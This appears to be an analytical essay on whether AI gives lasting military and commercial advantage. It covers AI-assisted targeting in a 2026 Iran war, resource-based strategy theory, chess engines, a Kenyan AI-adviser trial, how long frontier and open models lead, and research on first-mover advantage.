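Burdette and colleagues compared quality with quantity using Lanchester's square law, an old model of battles in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit. In this model, a side's fighting strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

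In ScienceBlog's account of the report, 300 autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as an opponent, meet 950 cheaper drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the model predicts that the drones win with about 304 left. RAND took the nine-to-one ratio from the Second World War, when Germany's first jet fighter had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. The authors doubt that any side could do much better against a sophisticated rival.

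A higher action rate counts towards quality in this model. If a side's aircraft fire twice as often, they do twice the damage, which doubles the side's strength, whereas doubling the number of aircraft would quadruple it. Acting twice as often is therefore worth as much as having 41 percent more aircraft, since the square root of 2 is about 1.41. A higher rate can still decide a close battle. If the 300 jets fired 12 percent more often, they would narrowly beat the 950 drones.

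Real battles seldom meet the law's conditions. Some drones may not find the enemy, and a fast jet can sometimes leave the fight. The result still helps explain why the authors recommend that the US military use AI to exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Faster decisions may help with all four, but the authors don't list speed as a separate goal.

### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

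On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran in which AI helped to choose targets on a scale not seen before. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's model Claude, to combine satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. According to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, the system proposed hundreds of targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

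US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after one month at 13,000. This is a very high rate of action, but the figures don't show how much AI contributed to it, because nobody has published an estimate of what the same forces would have struck without it, and the Pentagon declined to tell Newsmax how Maven had performed.

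The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, which few armies could have managed, but his son succeeded him. O'Connor reported that almost nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which remained effectively blockaded.

In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, said that AI helped American leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react", which is almost exactly Boyd's argument. By July, according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor, he was telling Washington that he had mostly exhausted his list of targets. The bottleneck had moved from finding and striking targets to knowing which further strikes, if any, would change Iran's behaviour.

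Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The outcome fits his view but doesn't prove that the software failed. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as designed. The United States also had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, long before it had Maven, and did not win decisively there either. Without the strikes, Iran might have done more damage than it has.

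A rate of 1,000 targets a day leaves an average of 86 seconds between strikes, but many people can check targets at once. If a careful check took half an hour, 21 people on duty around the clock could check them all. But Feldstein said that in practice operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. On the first day a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Newsmax cites an Iranian figure of 168 children. Newsmax adds that the building had once been part of a military complex, and media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so AI's role is still uncertain.

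An earlier case shows that finding an extra target can be worse than finding none. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 US raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the three men inside died, and the third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

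Shabibi also examined Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. He could not tell which strikes Maven had aided, because that information is classified.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, rather than whether a person or a machine decides. In Boyd's terms, an army that strikes 400 targets a day without finding out what the strikes achieved has skipped the observation its next decision depends on. A News reports that Maven also analyses the results of strikes. That would help an army judge whether it hit its target, but it is much harder to measure whether the hit brought the war closer to an end.

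## Does the advantage survive once rivals have the same tools?

An army that can move its boats every four hours stops confusing the enemy once the enemy can move its guns just as quickly. In rock-paper-scissors, Dynamite gave no advantage once both players had it. If AI works the same way, the advantage it gives should end when rivals adopt it. But rivals may not have the same tool, and two actors who do may not benefit equally. Most of the theory and evidence on this comes from research on firms.

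### Barney's four tests

The resource-based view explains why some firms earn more than others by looking at what they own and know, rather than at the industry they are in. The management scholar Jay Barney gave it its best-known form in 1991. In the version that business schools usually teach, a resource brings a sustained competitive advantage only if it passes four tests. It must be valuable, so that the firm earns more or spends less because of it. It must be rare, so that few rivals have it. It must be hard to imitate, and the firm must be organised to use it. (In place of the last test, Barney's 1991 article required that rivals have no substitute that does the same job.)

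In the street of bakeries, the new oven is valuable, but it is rare only until the other bakers buy one. The site beside the railway station is valuable, rare and hard to imitate, because there is no other plot next to the station. But the site earns little if the shop isn't organised to use it, for example if the baker opens at ten, after the commuters have gone.

Software on general sale lacks three protections that can keep rivals from copying a resource. The owner may have got the resource through events that nobody can repeat, such as buying land before the railway came. The resource may depend on relationships among many people. Or nobody, including the owner, may know exactly what makes it work, which scholars call causal ambiguity.

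### The case that AI fails the tests

Barney, David Wingate and Barclay Burns apply this reasoning to AI in *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025). They accept that AI is valuable but argue that it is neither unique to any firm nor hard to imitate, so it will benefit whole markets without giving any firm an advantage.

They consider what a firm might try to keep from its rivals. A firm with enough money and hardware can have the largest models, but small models soon catch up. By 2025, they write, models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) performed as well as earlier models with 70 billion. Algorithms reach rivals because researchers publish them and engineers change jobs. Private data is a firm's best protection, but they expect future models to need only a little of it.

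They also expect AI to make firms more alike. In the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*, Barney imagines several people asking an AI system for seven toothbrush innovations and all getting about the same list. The overlap among AI-generated product ideas supports him. Wingate and colleagues conclude that the differences AI leaves between firms, which they call "residual heterogeneity", will matter more. If several startups build therapy chatbots on the same few models, the best prompt may put one ahead for a while, but they expect a lasting advantage to come from something else, such as business relationships that bring in patients.

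The logic is hard to fault, since a resource that every firm has can't explain why one of them earns more. The prediction that every firm will have AI is weaker. The authors support it with a list of earlier technologies that they think no longer give anyone an advantage, including semiconductor factories. Yet only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 brief from an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives specialised chip manufacturing as an example of a structurally concentrated market.

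The authors also write that every serious advance "ultimately" reaches every company, but they don't say how long that takes. They concede that AI will bring temporary advantages, and a firm that earns extra profit for five years has gained a great deal even if that profit then ends.

They advise firms to rely on human creativity because they assume that AI recombines what it has seen but struggles to go beyond it. They based this assumption on models of GPT-4's generation, and models have improved a great deal since. If AI becomes more original, firms will have fewer ways to differ. That would strengthen the claim that AI makes firms alike but weaken the advice to rely on human creativity.

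### Can a firm make AI its own?

In *Competitive Advantages Through Artificial Intelligence*, Kemp starts from the same difficulty but is more hopeful. Kemp argues that AI in its ordinary state is a poor source of advantage, but that a firm can change this by tying AI to its own experience, structure and relationships. Kemp calls the result "situated AI".

| Weakness of ordinary AI | What the firm can do | Kemp's example |
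|---|---|---|
| Generic: the same method learns much the same thing in any firm | Grounding: choose which experiences the AI learns from | Booking.com tries out special deals on customers to learn their preferences |
| Explicit: it exists as files and formulas that others can take | Bounding: limit what rivals' AI can learn from | Universal Music asked Spotify and Apple Music to stop bots from collecting its songs |
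| Myopic: it doesn't see beyond its own task | Recasting: rearrange algorithms and routines so that they fit each other and the strategy | Microsoft put a chatbot beside Bing's ordinary search results |

Myopia is easiest to see in another of Kemp's cases. A budget airline's AI may correctly calculate that a customer could pay $2,000 for a short flight, without accounting for how that price would clash with the airline's reputation for low prices.

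Kemp doesn't think unique data is enough to protect a firm's advantage. If two firms hold different holiday photographs that show the same patterns, AI systems trained on them may behave alike. A firm is safer if its own experts label the training examples. Experts can often pick the right answer without being able to explain it, so a rival that wanted the same AI would need the same experts.

That is plausible, but the protection then comes from the experts' knowledge, which was already hard to copy before anyone trained a model on it. So Kemp disagrees with Wingate and colleagues less than their titles suggest. They differ mainly over how much private knowledge a model will need to do a firm's work well. If a general model needs only a few examples, grounding will protect very little. Kemp illustrates a theory but does not test it, and some of the illustrations are only attempts. Universal's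 request, for instance, shows what bounding looks like but not that it works.

Others argue that a firm doesn't need special AI, because the advantage moves to complementary assets. Csaszar and colleagues expected this if AI came to surpass the best human strategists. Suppose an AI tool costs $200,000 a year to run and adds $1 of profit per customer. A firm with a million customers would gain $800,000 a year, while one with 100,000 would lose $100,000. The tool would widen the gap between them even though both can buy it. The AI is neither rare nor hard to imitate, so it fails Barney's tests, but it makes a large customer base more valuable. This assumes competition doesn't force the larger firm to pass the gain on to customers through lower prices.

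### Chess with an engine for everyone

Chess is a rare case in which we can observe what happens to an existing advantage once everyone can get the same tool. Chess programs, or engines, play far better than people, and the best are free or cost about $60. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) examines 112 players in 3,281 tournaments between 2000 and 2017. In conventional tournaments, players had no help. In "centaur" tournaments, they could consult an engine at any time. In engine tournaments, a person selected the engine, adjusted its settings and managed it, but the engine chose every move.

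In conventional chess, a player whose rating was one standard deviation higher, or about 183 points, was roughly 22 percentage points more likely to win. In the other two formats, which used AI, this advantage almost vanished, and a higher-rated engine gave no detectable advantage.

Skill at working with engines did matter. The researchers estimated it from each player's earlier results in centaur or engine tournaments. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points, about a third of the effect of ordinary chess skill in conventional play.

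This skill was unrelated to conventional chess skill in centaur games, and perhaps negatively related in engine games. The researchers could trace the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten had studied computing or data science, and only six had an official chess rating. Those six averaged 1,994, just below the 2,000 that the US Chess Federation requires of an "expert". So some players still had an advantage when everyone had access to engines, but they were different people from those who had it in conventional chess. A firm that leads its industry today can't assume that it will also be the best at using AI.

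The evidence for the new skill is weaker than the evidence that the old one lost its value. The researchers inferred the skill from past results, so their finding is partly that past winners kept winning. A second measure, the number of different engines a player had used, also predicted fewer losses in centaur games. But the researchers could not find a single account of exactly how people add value in engine chess. They treat this as causal ambiguity, which would make the skill hard to copy, but it may also mean people add little. Their main analysis included 905 centaur games but only 122 engine games.

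Draws also became more common with better tools, rising from 39 percent of conventional games to 54 percent of centaur games and 77 percent of engine games. Even a real difference in skill decides fewer games when more of them are drawn. Chess may exaggerate this effect, because perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, whereas a business can always try to lower its prices or develop a new product.

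Private chess engines did not stay ahead for long. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which used neural networks, beat the leading open engine in laboratory tests. Within months, anyone could download Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on the same idea, and in 2019 it won the world championship for chess engines.

Sometimes, though, using a tool builds skill that rivals can't acquire just by getting the same tool. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Training with AI* describes a study of more than 20,000 players and 500,000 games, which found that access to chess computers in the 1970s and 1980s measurably improved people's play. The computers stood in for human training partners, who were scarce. Early owners could keep the skill they had gained after rivals bought machines, although those rivals could then start training too. But people who trained with the machines did not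 learn to exploit typically human mistakes, according to the institute's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research*.

### One AI adviser, 640 Kenyan businesses

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, but business owners must also decide which problem to work on. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, reports a trial of equal access to AI among 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses included farms, restaurants and car washes. From May to November 2023, a random half could ask a GPT-4 business adviser questions on WhatsApp. The others received business-training guides from the International Labour Organization, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works.

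On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue or profit. But it made businesses that had been in the weaker half before the trial do nearly 10 percent worse, while it may have made those in the stronger half do about 15 percent better. If a weak shop earned $100 a week and a strong one $200, effects of that size would change their earnings to $90 and $230, widening the gap from $100 to $140 even though both owners had the same tool.

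Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that every owner received both generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, and ideas that fitted the business. Weaker owners more often followed the generic suggestions, which raised their costs or cut their margins without bringing in enough new customers. Stronger owners chose the ideas that suited their businesses. For example, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

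Csaszar and colleagues found that AI improved the business plans of weak founders most, which looks like the opposite of the Kenyan result. The tasks explain much of the difference. In Csaszar's experiment, AI wrote most of the plan and nobody had to choose what to do next. The Kenyan owners did have to choose, and the AI adviser gave them more options but not the judgement to pick between them. Judgement is valuable and hard to copy, so the Kenyan result fits Barney's theory well, though it fits less well with the idea that everyone with access to AI will gain from it.

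The result for stronger owners is less certain than the word "best" in the article's title suggests, and six months is too short to show a lasting advantage. Four in five owners had never used generative AI before, and the model tested is now old. The researchers suggest giving an AI adviser more information about the business, such as its accounts and competitors, so that it can filter out unsuitable advice. If that worked, the owner's judgement would matter less.

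### What happens across whole economies?

Larger samples show that firms with access to AI do not always use it. In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) found that larger firms in 15 OECD countries were more likely to use AI and other advanced digital technologies, and that differences between industries did not explain this. Education, computing skills and the digital systems a firm already had were critical to adoption. A firm needs these to pass Barney's fourth test, and it can't acquire them as quickly as a software subscription.

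Another OECD paper, *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), looks at whether AI is associated with market power, a firm's ability to keep its prices above its costs. The answer differs between firms that use AI and firms that develop it. Among users, adopting older, non-generative AI was not associated with a significant increase in market power, which is roughly what Wingate and colleagues would predict.

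Developers seem to do better. Markups (the amount by which prices exceed costs) grew faster where there was more AI-related patenting, especially in information and communication technology, where AI is the product. Sales were also more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated. These are correlations, and causation may run the other way, because firms with high markups can afford more research.

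The paper's evidence on generative AI is only descriptive and is based on firms' exposure to the technology rather than their gains from it. It points to opportunities for smaller firms and advantages for firms that already have stronger capabilities. The Kenyan trial suggests that both could happen at once, with small firms gaining if they are well run.

### How long does a developer stay ahead?

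AI developers and the firms that use their models compete in different markets. If a new developer takes the lead every few weeks and sells to everyone, no customer gains a lasting advantage from access to the best model. A firm can still beat its competitors with last year's model if it uses that model better.

Leading AI models rarely stay on top for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

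Competition among AI developers has benefited buyers. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the same period, the price of output of a given quality fell by nearly 80 percent. A firm whose rival subscribes to a better model can usually subscribe to it as well.

Counting how often the leading model changes makes developers' positions look less secure than they are, because a company's new model can overtake its own previous one. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April 2026, above the 157.9 of its own GPT-5.4 Pro from March. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June. The margins of error on these scores span more than ten points, so some changes of lead may also be too small to matter.

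The ranking of countries has changed even less. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A follower that stays seven months behind eventually matches each of the leader's models, but by then the leader has a better one. Whether this gives the leader a lasting advantage depends on how the models are used. A seven-month lead matters little to a firm that wants to sort invoices, because an older model can do that. It could matter a great deal in a contest won by whoever has the better model at the time, although the leader must keep spending to stay ahead.

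### How far behind are the open models?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters. A rival can therefore have at least the capability of the best open-weight model, even if no leading company will sell to it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap in capability was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

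Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index in June and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to the four-month estimate, the true lag would be closer to eight months. But the private results may overstate the gap, because testers sometimes ran open models through outside companies that may have served weaker versions.

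The newest figures also suggest a longer lag in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and a September estimate of about seven months for understanding furniture assembly. These tests are narrower than the general index, so they don't show that open models have fallen further behind overall.

### Who gets the strongest models, and how many copies?

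Access is least equal where developers consider a model dangerous. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra was the first model OpenAI had judged to cross the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. A security company in that group has capabilities that competitors outside it can't buy.

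If open models stay six to seven months behind in this field, outsiders will have something comparable by the spring of 2027. Until then, the testers can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before others learn to exploit them. The advantage is perishable, as Danzig said, but some of its benefits may last because those repairs will remain after the exclusive access ends.

The restriction matters less for attacks that an older model can already carry out. When programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, they may publish the repaired code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3, an open model, had used such fixes to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

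Developers can also favour their own businesses. The OECD warns that many leading technology companies make models, rent out computing power and sell services to consumers, so they can give their own products preference. It adds that selective access to the most capable models can favour large incumbents in fields such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. In such cases, a developer's lead gives the businesses it favours an advantage, and frequent changes in which model ranks first are less reassuring to everyone else.

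Even with identical models, rivals may not be able to afford the same amount of work. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the OECD notes that AI agents use far more tokens per task than a chatbot does. If the price per token fell by 80 percent but an agent used 50 times as many tokens as a chatbot, each task would cost ten times as much. The actor with more money can therefore still have an advantage when token prices fall.

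Translating Bun cost $165,000. At that price, a firm with $16.5 million could pay for a hundred such jobs at once, while a rival with $165,000 could pay for one. Large firms have always been able to outspend small ones, but they used to have to find, hire and train people before the work could begin. Agents let them turn money into completed work faster, provided someone can check the results.

Money is not rare in Barney's sense, since a small firm with a good enough project can borrow. A larger budget also helps less than it seems to when the firm needs only one good answer, because returns diminish quickly, as they did with the ninety river plans. It helps most when every job is useful by itself, as when a firm with a hundred old programs to translate gets a hundred translated programs while its rival gets one.

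## How does this argument differ from the case for first movers?

A firm that can pay for a hundred AI jobs at once will sometimes reach a market first. Business scholars have studied since the 1970s whether doing so benefits a firm. That research is about the order in which rivals move, whereas an action advantage is about how often an actor moves and which moves are available to it. An actor that moves constantly can still always arrive after a rival that rarely moves.

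### How pioneers keep a lead, and how they lose it

According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, business schools and consultants in the 1970s and early 1980s told firms to be first, and few people questioned the advice. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, reviewed the research and asked what would let a pioneer, the first firm in a market, keep its gains. They identified three mechanisms:

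- **Technological leadership.** The pioneer gains experience before its rivals do, which lowers its costs, or it wins a patent.
- **Scarce assets.** The pioneer buys the best sites, supplies or other inputs while they are still available.
- **Switching costs.** Customers lose time or money if they move to a later brand.

A first mover can gain an advantage by learning to produce more efficiently, buying up scarce assets, or making it harder for customers to switch. The first baker on a street, for example, might learn to waste less dough, rent the shop beside the station, and persuade cafés to buy slicers that fit only its loaves. In a later encyclopedia entry, *first mover advantage* (Lieberman, 2010), Lieberman added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. He argued that an early lead lasts only if at least one of these four conditions holds. He also thought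 that buying up scarce assets seldom brings a large advantage in practice, and that a technological lead is hard to keep where technology moves quickly.

Later entrants also have advantages. They can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, such as research or teaching customers what the product does. They can wait until they know which design most customers want. New technology may give them a way into the market that the pioneer doesn't control, and the pioneer may respond slowly because of inertia. Inertia can even be sensible if the pioneer earns more by collecting profits from a shrinking market share than by spending to defend it.

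A latecomer can overtake an earlier entrant. Star began selling safety razors in 1876, and Gillette, which began in 1903, overtook it. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) attributes Gillette's success to continuing innovation.

### Why early studies made pioneers look successful

Much of the early evidence for first-mover advantage came from PIMS, a database in which managers described their own businesses. Pioneers in it had an average market share of about 29 percent, and almost half were market leaders. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, doubted these figures because the database left out pioneers that had failed. Managers also decided for themselves whether their firm had been "one of the pioneers", and 52 percent of the firms said yes, including several competitors in the same product category.

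Golder and Tellis instead looked for articles and books written while each market was forming. When Xerox entered the market for office copiers in 1959, Business Week reported that about 30 manufacturers were already selling them. Business magazines of the 1960s praised Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising, a role that readers today might attribute to McDonald's.

One study measured how pioneers performed in 36 product categories. It counted a pioneer as a failure if its original brand was no longer on sale in the category. It defined an early leader as the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

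| | Pioneers in PIMS | All pioneers, Golder and Tellis | Early leaders, Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Failed | Left out | 47% | 8% |
| Led the market when studied | Almost half | 11% | More than half |

Much of the difference comes from leaving out the pioneers that failed. The 19 surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19 percent. Including the 17 failures, each with a share of zero, lowers the average to 10 percent. The remaining gap between 19 and 29 percent probably exists partly because many of the "pioneers" in PIMS were successful followers.

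Supporters of early entry had also cited a list on which 19 of the 25 leading brands of 1923 still led in 1983. Golder and Tellis studied 12 of the brands' product categories in detail and found only one, vegetable shortening, in which the pioneer still led. The list shows that leaders can last a long time, but most of them had not been the first to enter their categories.

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. That doesn't make waiting 13 years a good plan, since waiting doesn't guarantee that a firm will become an early leader. The category leaves out followers that failed, much as PIMS left out failed pioneers.

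It is also unclear whether pioneers did worse than the average entrant. The study covered about 500 brands in 50 categories, or ten per category. If those were all the brands that ever entered, the average share would be at most 10 percent, counting failures as zero, and pioneers would have done about as well as the average entrant. If many brands are missing from the records, pioneers did better than average.

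A critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought the study's 47 percent failure rate was too high, because many start-ups close when their owners sell them at a profit. The objection has merit, since the study would count an owner who sold to a rival as a failure if the rival then dropped the brand.

Later research, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review, has mostly cast doubt on the advantage of being first. In 1997 VanderWerf and Mahon found that studies were far more likely to report a pioneer advantage if they measured success by market share. After excluding those studies and some others with questionable designs, they found no evidence of an advantage. In 2003 Boulding and Christen found that being first lowered long-run profits on average. Lieberman himself now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", although he still considers the problem of missing failures unsolved.

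Pioneers seem to do worst where products improve quickly. In Golder and Tellis's study, 67 percent of pioneers in durable goods failed, compared with 28 percent in non-durable goods, a difference they attributed to faster technological change in durables. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in categories where later entrants gained a lot from using newer technology, which it calls high "vintage effects". European mobile operators that pioneered 2G networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when 3G arrived. Leading AI models typically stay on top for only weeks, so being first with a new model is probably worth little by itself.

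### Entering twenty markets at once

Suppose a software firm used to enter two markets a year, and AI agents now let it enter twenty in a month. Nobody else sells in fifteen of them, so its higher action rate has made it the first mover there. A patent protects it in one of the fifteen. In two others, customers would have to retrain their staff to use a rival's product, and in a fourth, the firm runs a marketplace where buyers and sellers each join because the other group is there. The firm may keep its lead in those four markets, but in the other eleven it has mainly shown its rivals what customers want.

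Still, making many entries can pay even if most of them fail. Suppose a lasting lead is worth $10 million, each pioneer has an 11 percent chance of getting one, and the others earn nothing. An entry is then worth $1.1 million on average. If each entry costs $2 million, the firm loses money on average. If agents cut the cost to $200,000 without changing the odds of success, the firm gains an average of $900,000 per entry, or $18 million from twenty.

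Rivals with the same agents can enter cheaply too, which would probably reduce the pioneer's chance of keeping a lead. If that chance fell from 11 percent to 2 percent, the firm would only break even. A firm that has just opened in twenty markets may also be unable to commit the resources for large-scale production in any of them. Golder and Tellis cite the business historian Alfred Chandler, who found that the firm that makes this commitment tends to lead a market, whether or not it was first.

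Being able to act quickly can also give a firm reason to wait. If one firm needs three months to launch a product and its rivals need twelve, it can watch a pioneer for nine months and still launch as soon as a rival that started immediately. Lieberman's *first mover advantage* notes that experts often give established firms similar advice, which is to track a new market and enter when it begins to grow quickly. Faster execution would let these firms learn more before committing.

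AI may also weaken some of the older mechanisms. If agents that can translate a program like Bun in days can also move a customer's data and custom software from one supplier to another, switching costs will protect pioneers less. Contracts and staff habits would still make it hard for customers to leave.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied these arguments to the companies that build AI. They wrote that an early developer might get scarce hardware, data or researchers before its competitors, but that later developers could free-ride on its research and would know more about the market and its regulation. They therefore treated a first-mover advantage in AI as an assumption that might be false.

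AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of each other, rather than a race with a finish line. If there is a finish line, only the order of arrival matters, and a slow developer with a long head start can win. In a perpetual race, a slow developer eventually loses its head start, so pace matters more.

### Who gained from the aircraft carrier?

Militaries can also be first without gaining much from it. The British Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the world's best at fighting with battleships, so it used carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The Japanese and American navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield and strike by itself. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, uses this case in *Artificial Intelligence, International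 Competition, and the Balance of Power* to argue that adoption matters as much as invention.

Britain had the aircraft carrier first, but the Japanese and American navies used it in a way that the Royal Navy did not. In the terms used here, Britain moved first and its rivals gained the action advantage. Horowitz describes a similar case in the mid-19th century, when every country in Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move and concentrate an army quickly.

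Copying a new way of fighting can take much longer than copying an idea. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. When Horowitz wrote in 2018, China had been working on it for two decades and was only becoming competent. Carrier warfare requires a navy to coordinate the ship, its aircraft and the rest of the fleet, which it can't learn from a blueprint.

Horowitz's theory of "adoption capacity" explains the spread of military innovations by what they cost and how much an organisation has to change to use them. Expensive hardware with no civilian use spreads more slowly than technology that companies want to sell. For military AI, he therefore argued that if armies can adapt commercial software, followers will catch up quickly and early leads will be short. But if the most important uses have no civilian counterpart, as with software that coordinates a whole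 battle, the first army to develop them could keep a larger lead.

Both futures seem to have partly come true. The Maven targeting system used Claude, a model that civilians also use. But a rival with an equally good model would still need the intelligence feeds, secure links and trained staff that make the model useful in war.

### When does an early lead matter to a country?

A company can profit from being first without giving its country a strategic advantage. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a test for when a government should give a technology special attention. They multiply three factors:

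Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the technology's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit to someone other than the firm or military branch making a decision, which can lead the decision-maker to invest too little. Nationalization is how much the effect is limited to one country rather than shared with its rivals. Because the factors are multiplied, a technology that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. Machine guns are important to an army, for example, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they need no special attention from national leaders.

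Ding and Dafoe describe several kinds of externality, of which "cumulative" externalities are the closest to first-mover advantage. These arise when experience, economies of scale or an early start makes it hard for others to enter. China's aircraft engine manufacturers, for example, still trailed the leaders despite government support, because research was expensive and the skills took a long time to learn. Some of the knowledge needed to build stealth fighters is spread across whole organisations, so a rival can't get it by stealing the plans or even by kidnapping engineers.

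Cumulative advantages usually fade as a technology matures and its design becomes standard. Steelmaking had reached that stage by the time of the US-Japanese trade disputes of the 1980s and 1990s. The United States was fairly willing to make concessions on steel but protected supercomputers more actively. Supercomputer makers used what they had learned from one generation to build the next, and early sales helped them build software libraries that rivals lacked. Ding and Dafoe use this history to illustrate their test, and don't claim to have proved that a government which follows it will become richer or stronger.

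They expect cumulative advantages from AI to differ between uses. An army would struggle to keep a lead in recognising objects in images or predicting supply needs, because both build directly on open civilian research. It might keep a lead for longer in advanced weapons, where AI must work within a complicated system. But they consider AI strategic mainly because of its benefits across the economy, which may take decades to arrive and which private investors can't fully capture. If they are right, a country could gain more by spreading AI widely than by inventing it first.

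Trying to protect an early lead can also damage it. American firms had about half of the world market for chipmaking machines. Stopping them from selling to China would slow China's progress, but it could also send customers and revenue to European and Japanese competitors, which would then gain the experience and scale that help a leader stay ahead.

### Does AI know-how spread faster than earlier military technology?

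Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a researcher at the US Army Cyber Institute, compared AI with nuclear weapons in a Modern War Institute article. The physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium and precision equipment are hard to get. AI also requires materials, but he argues that these are sold around the world and that some get past export controls. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

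Dotterrer gives two examples of copying. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside programmers produced improved versions within weeks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek combined techniques from Western research into a model that rivalled the best American ones, despite having far less computing power. He puts the best open models three months behind the best models overall, which is at the low end of recent estimates.

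The comparison with the bomb is uneven, though, because a nuclear weapon is a finished military capability, while an open model is closer to an ingredient of one. It would be fairer to compare how long rivals took to field earlier weapons with how long they take to field AI systems that work in battle, but Dotterrer doesn't measure how long fielding those AI systems takes.

Adoption speed matters more when rivals can copy an idea quickly. The inventing country's lead in putting an idea into service equals the time its rival needs to copy and adopt the idea, minus the time the inventor needs to adopt it. Suppose the inventor takes twelve months to adopt an idea and the rival takes six. If copying takes ten years, the inventor still leads by nine and a half years. If copying takes three months, the rival has the system in service three months before the inventor does.

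The Pentagon has told its forces to integrate commercial models within thirty days of public release. If the inventor in this example adopted that quickly, it would lead by about eight months. But installing a model is only part of adoption. The Royal Navy, for example, had carriers at sea and still missed their most important use.

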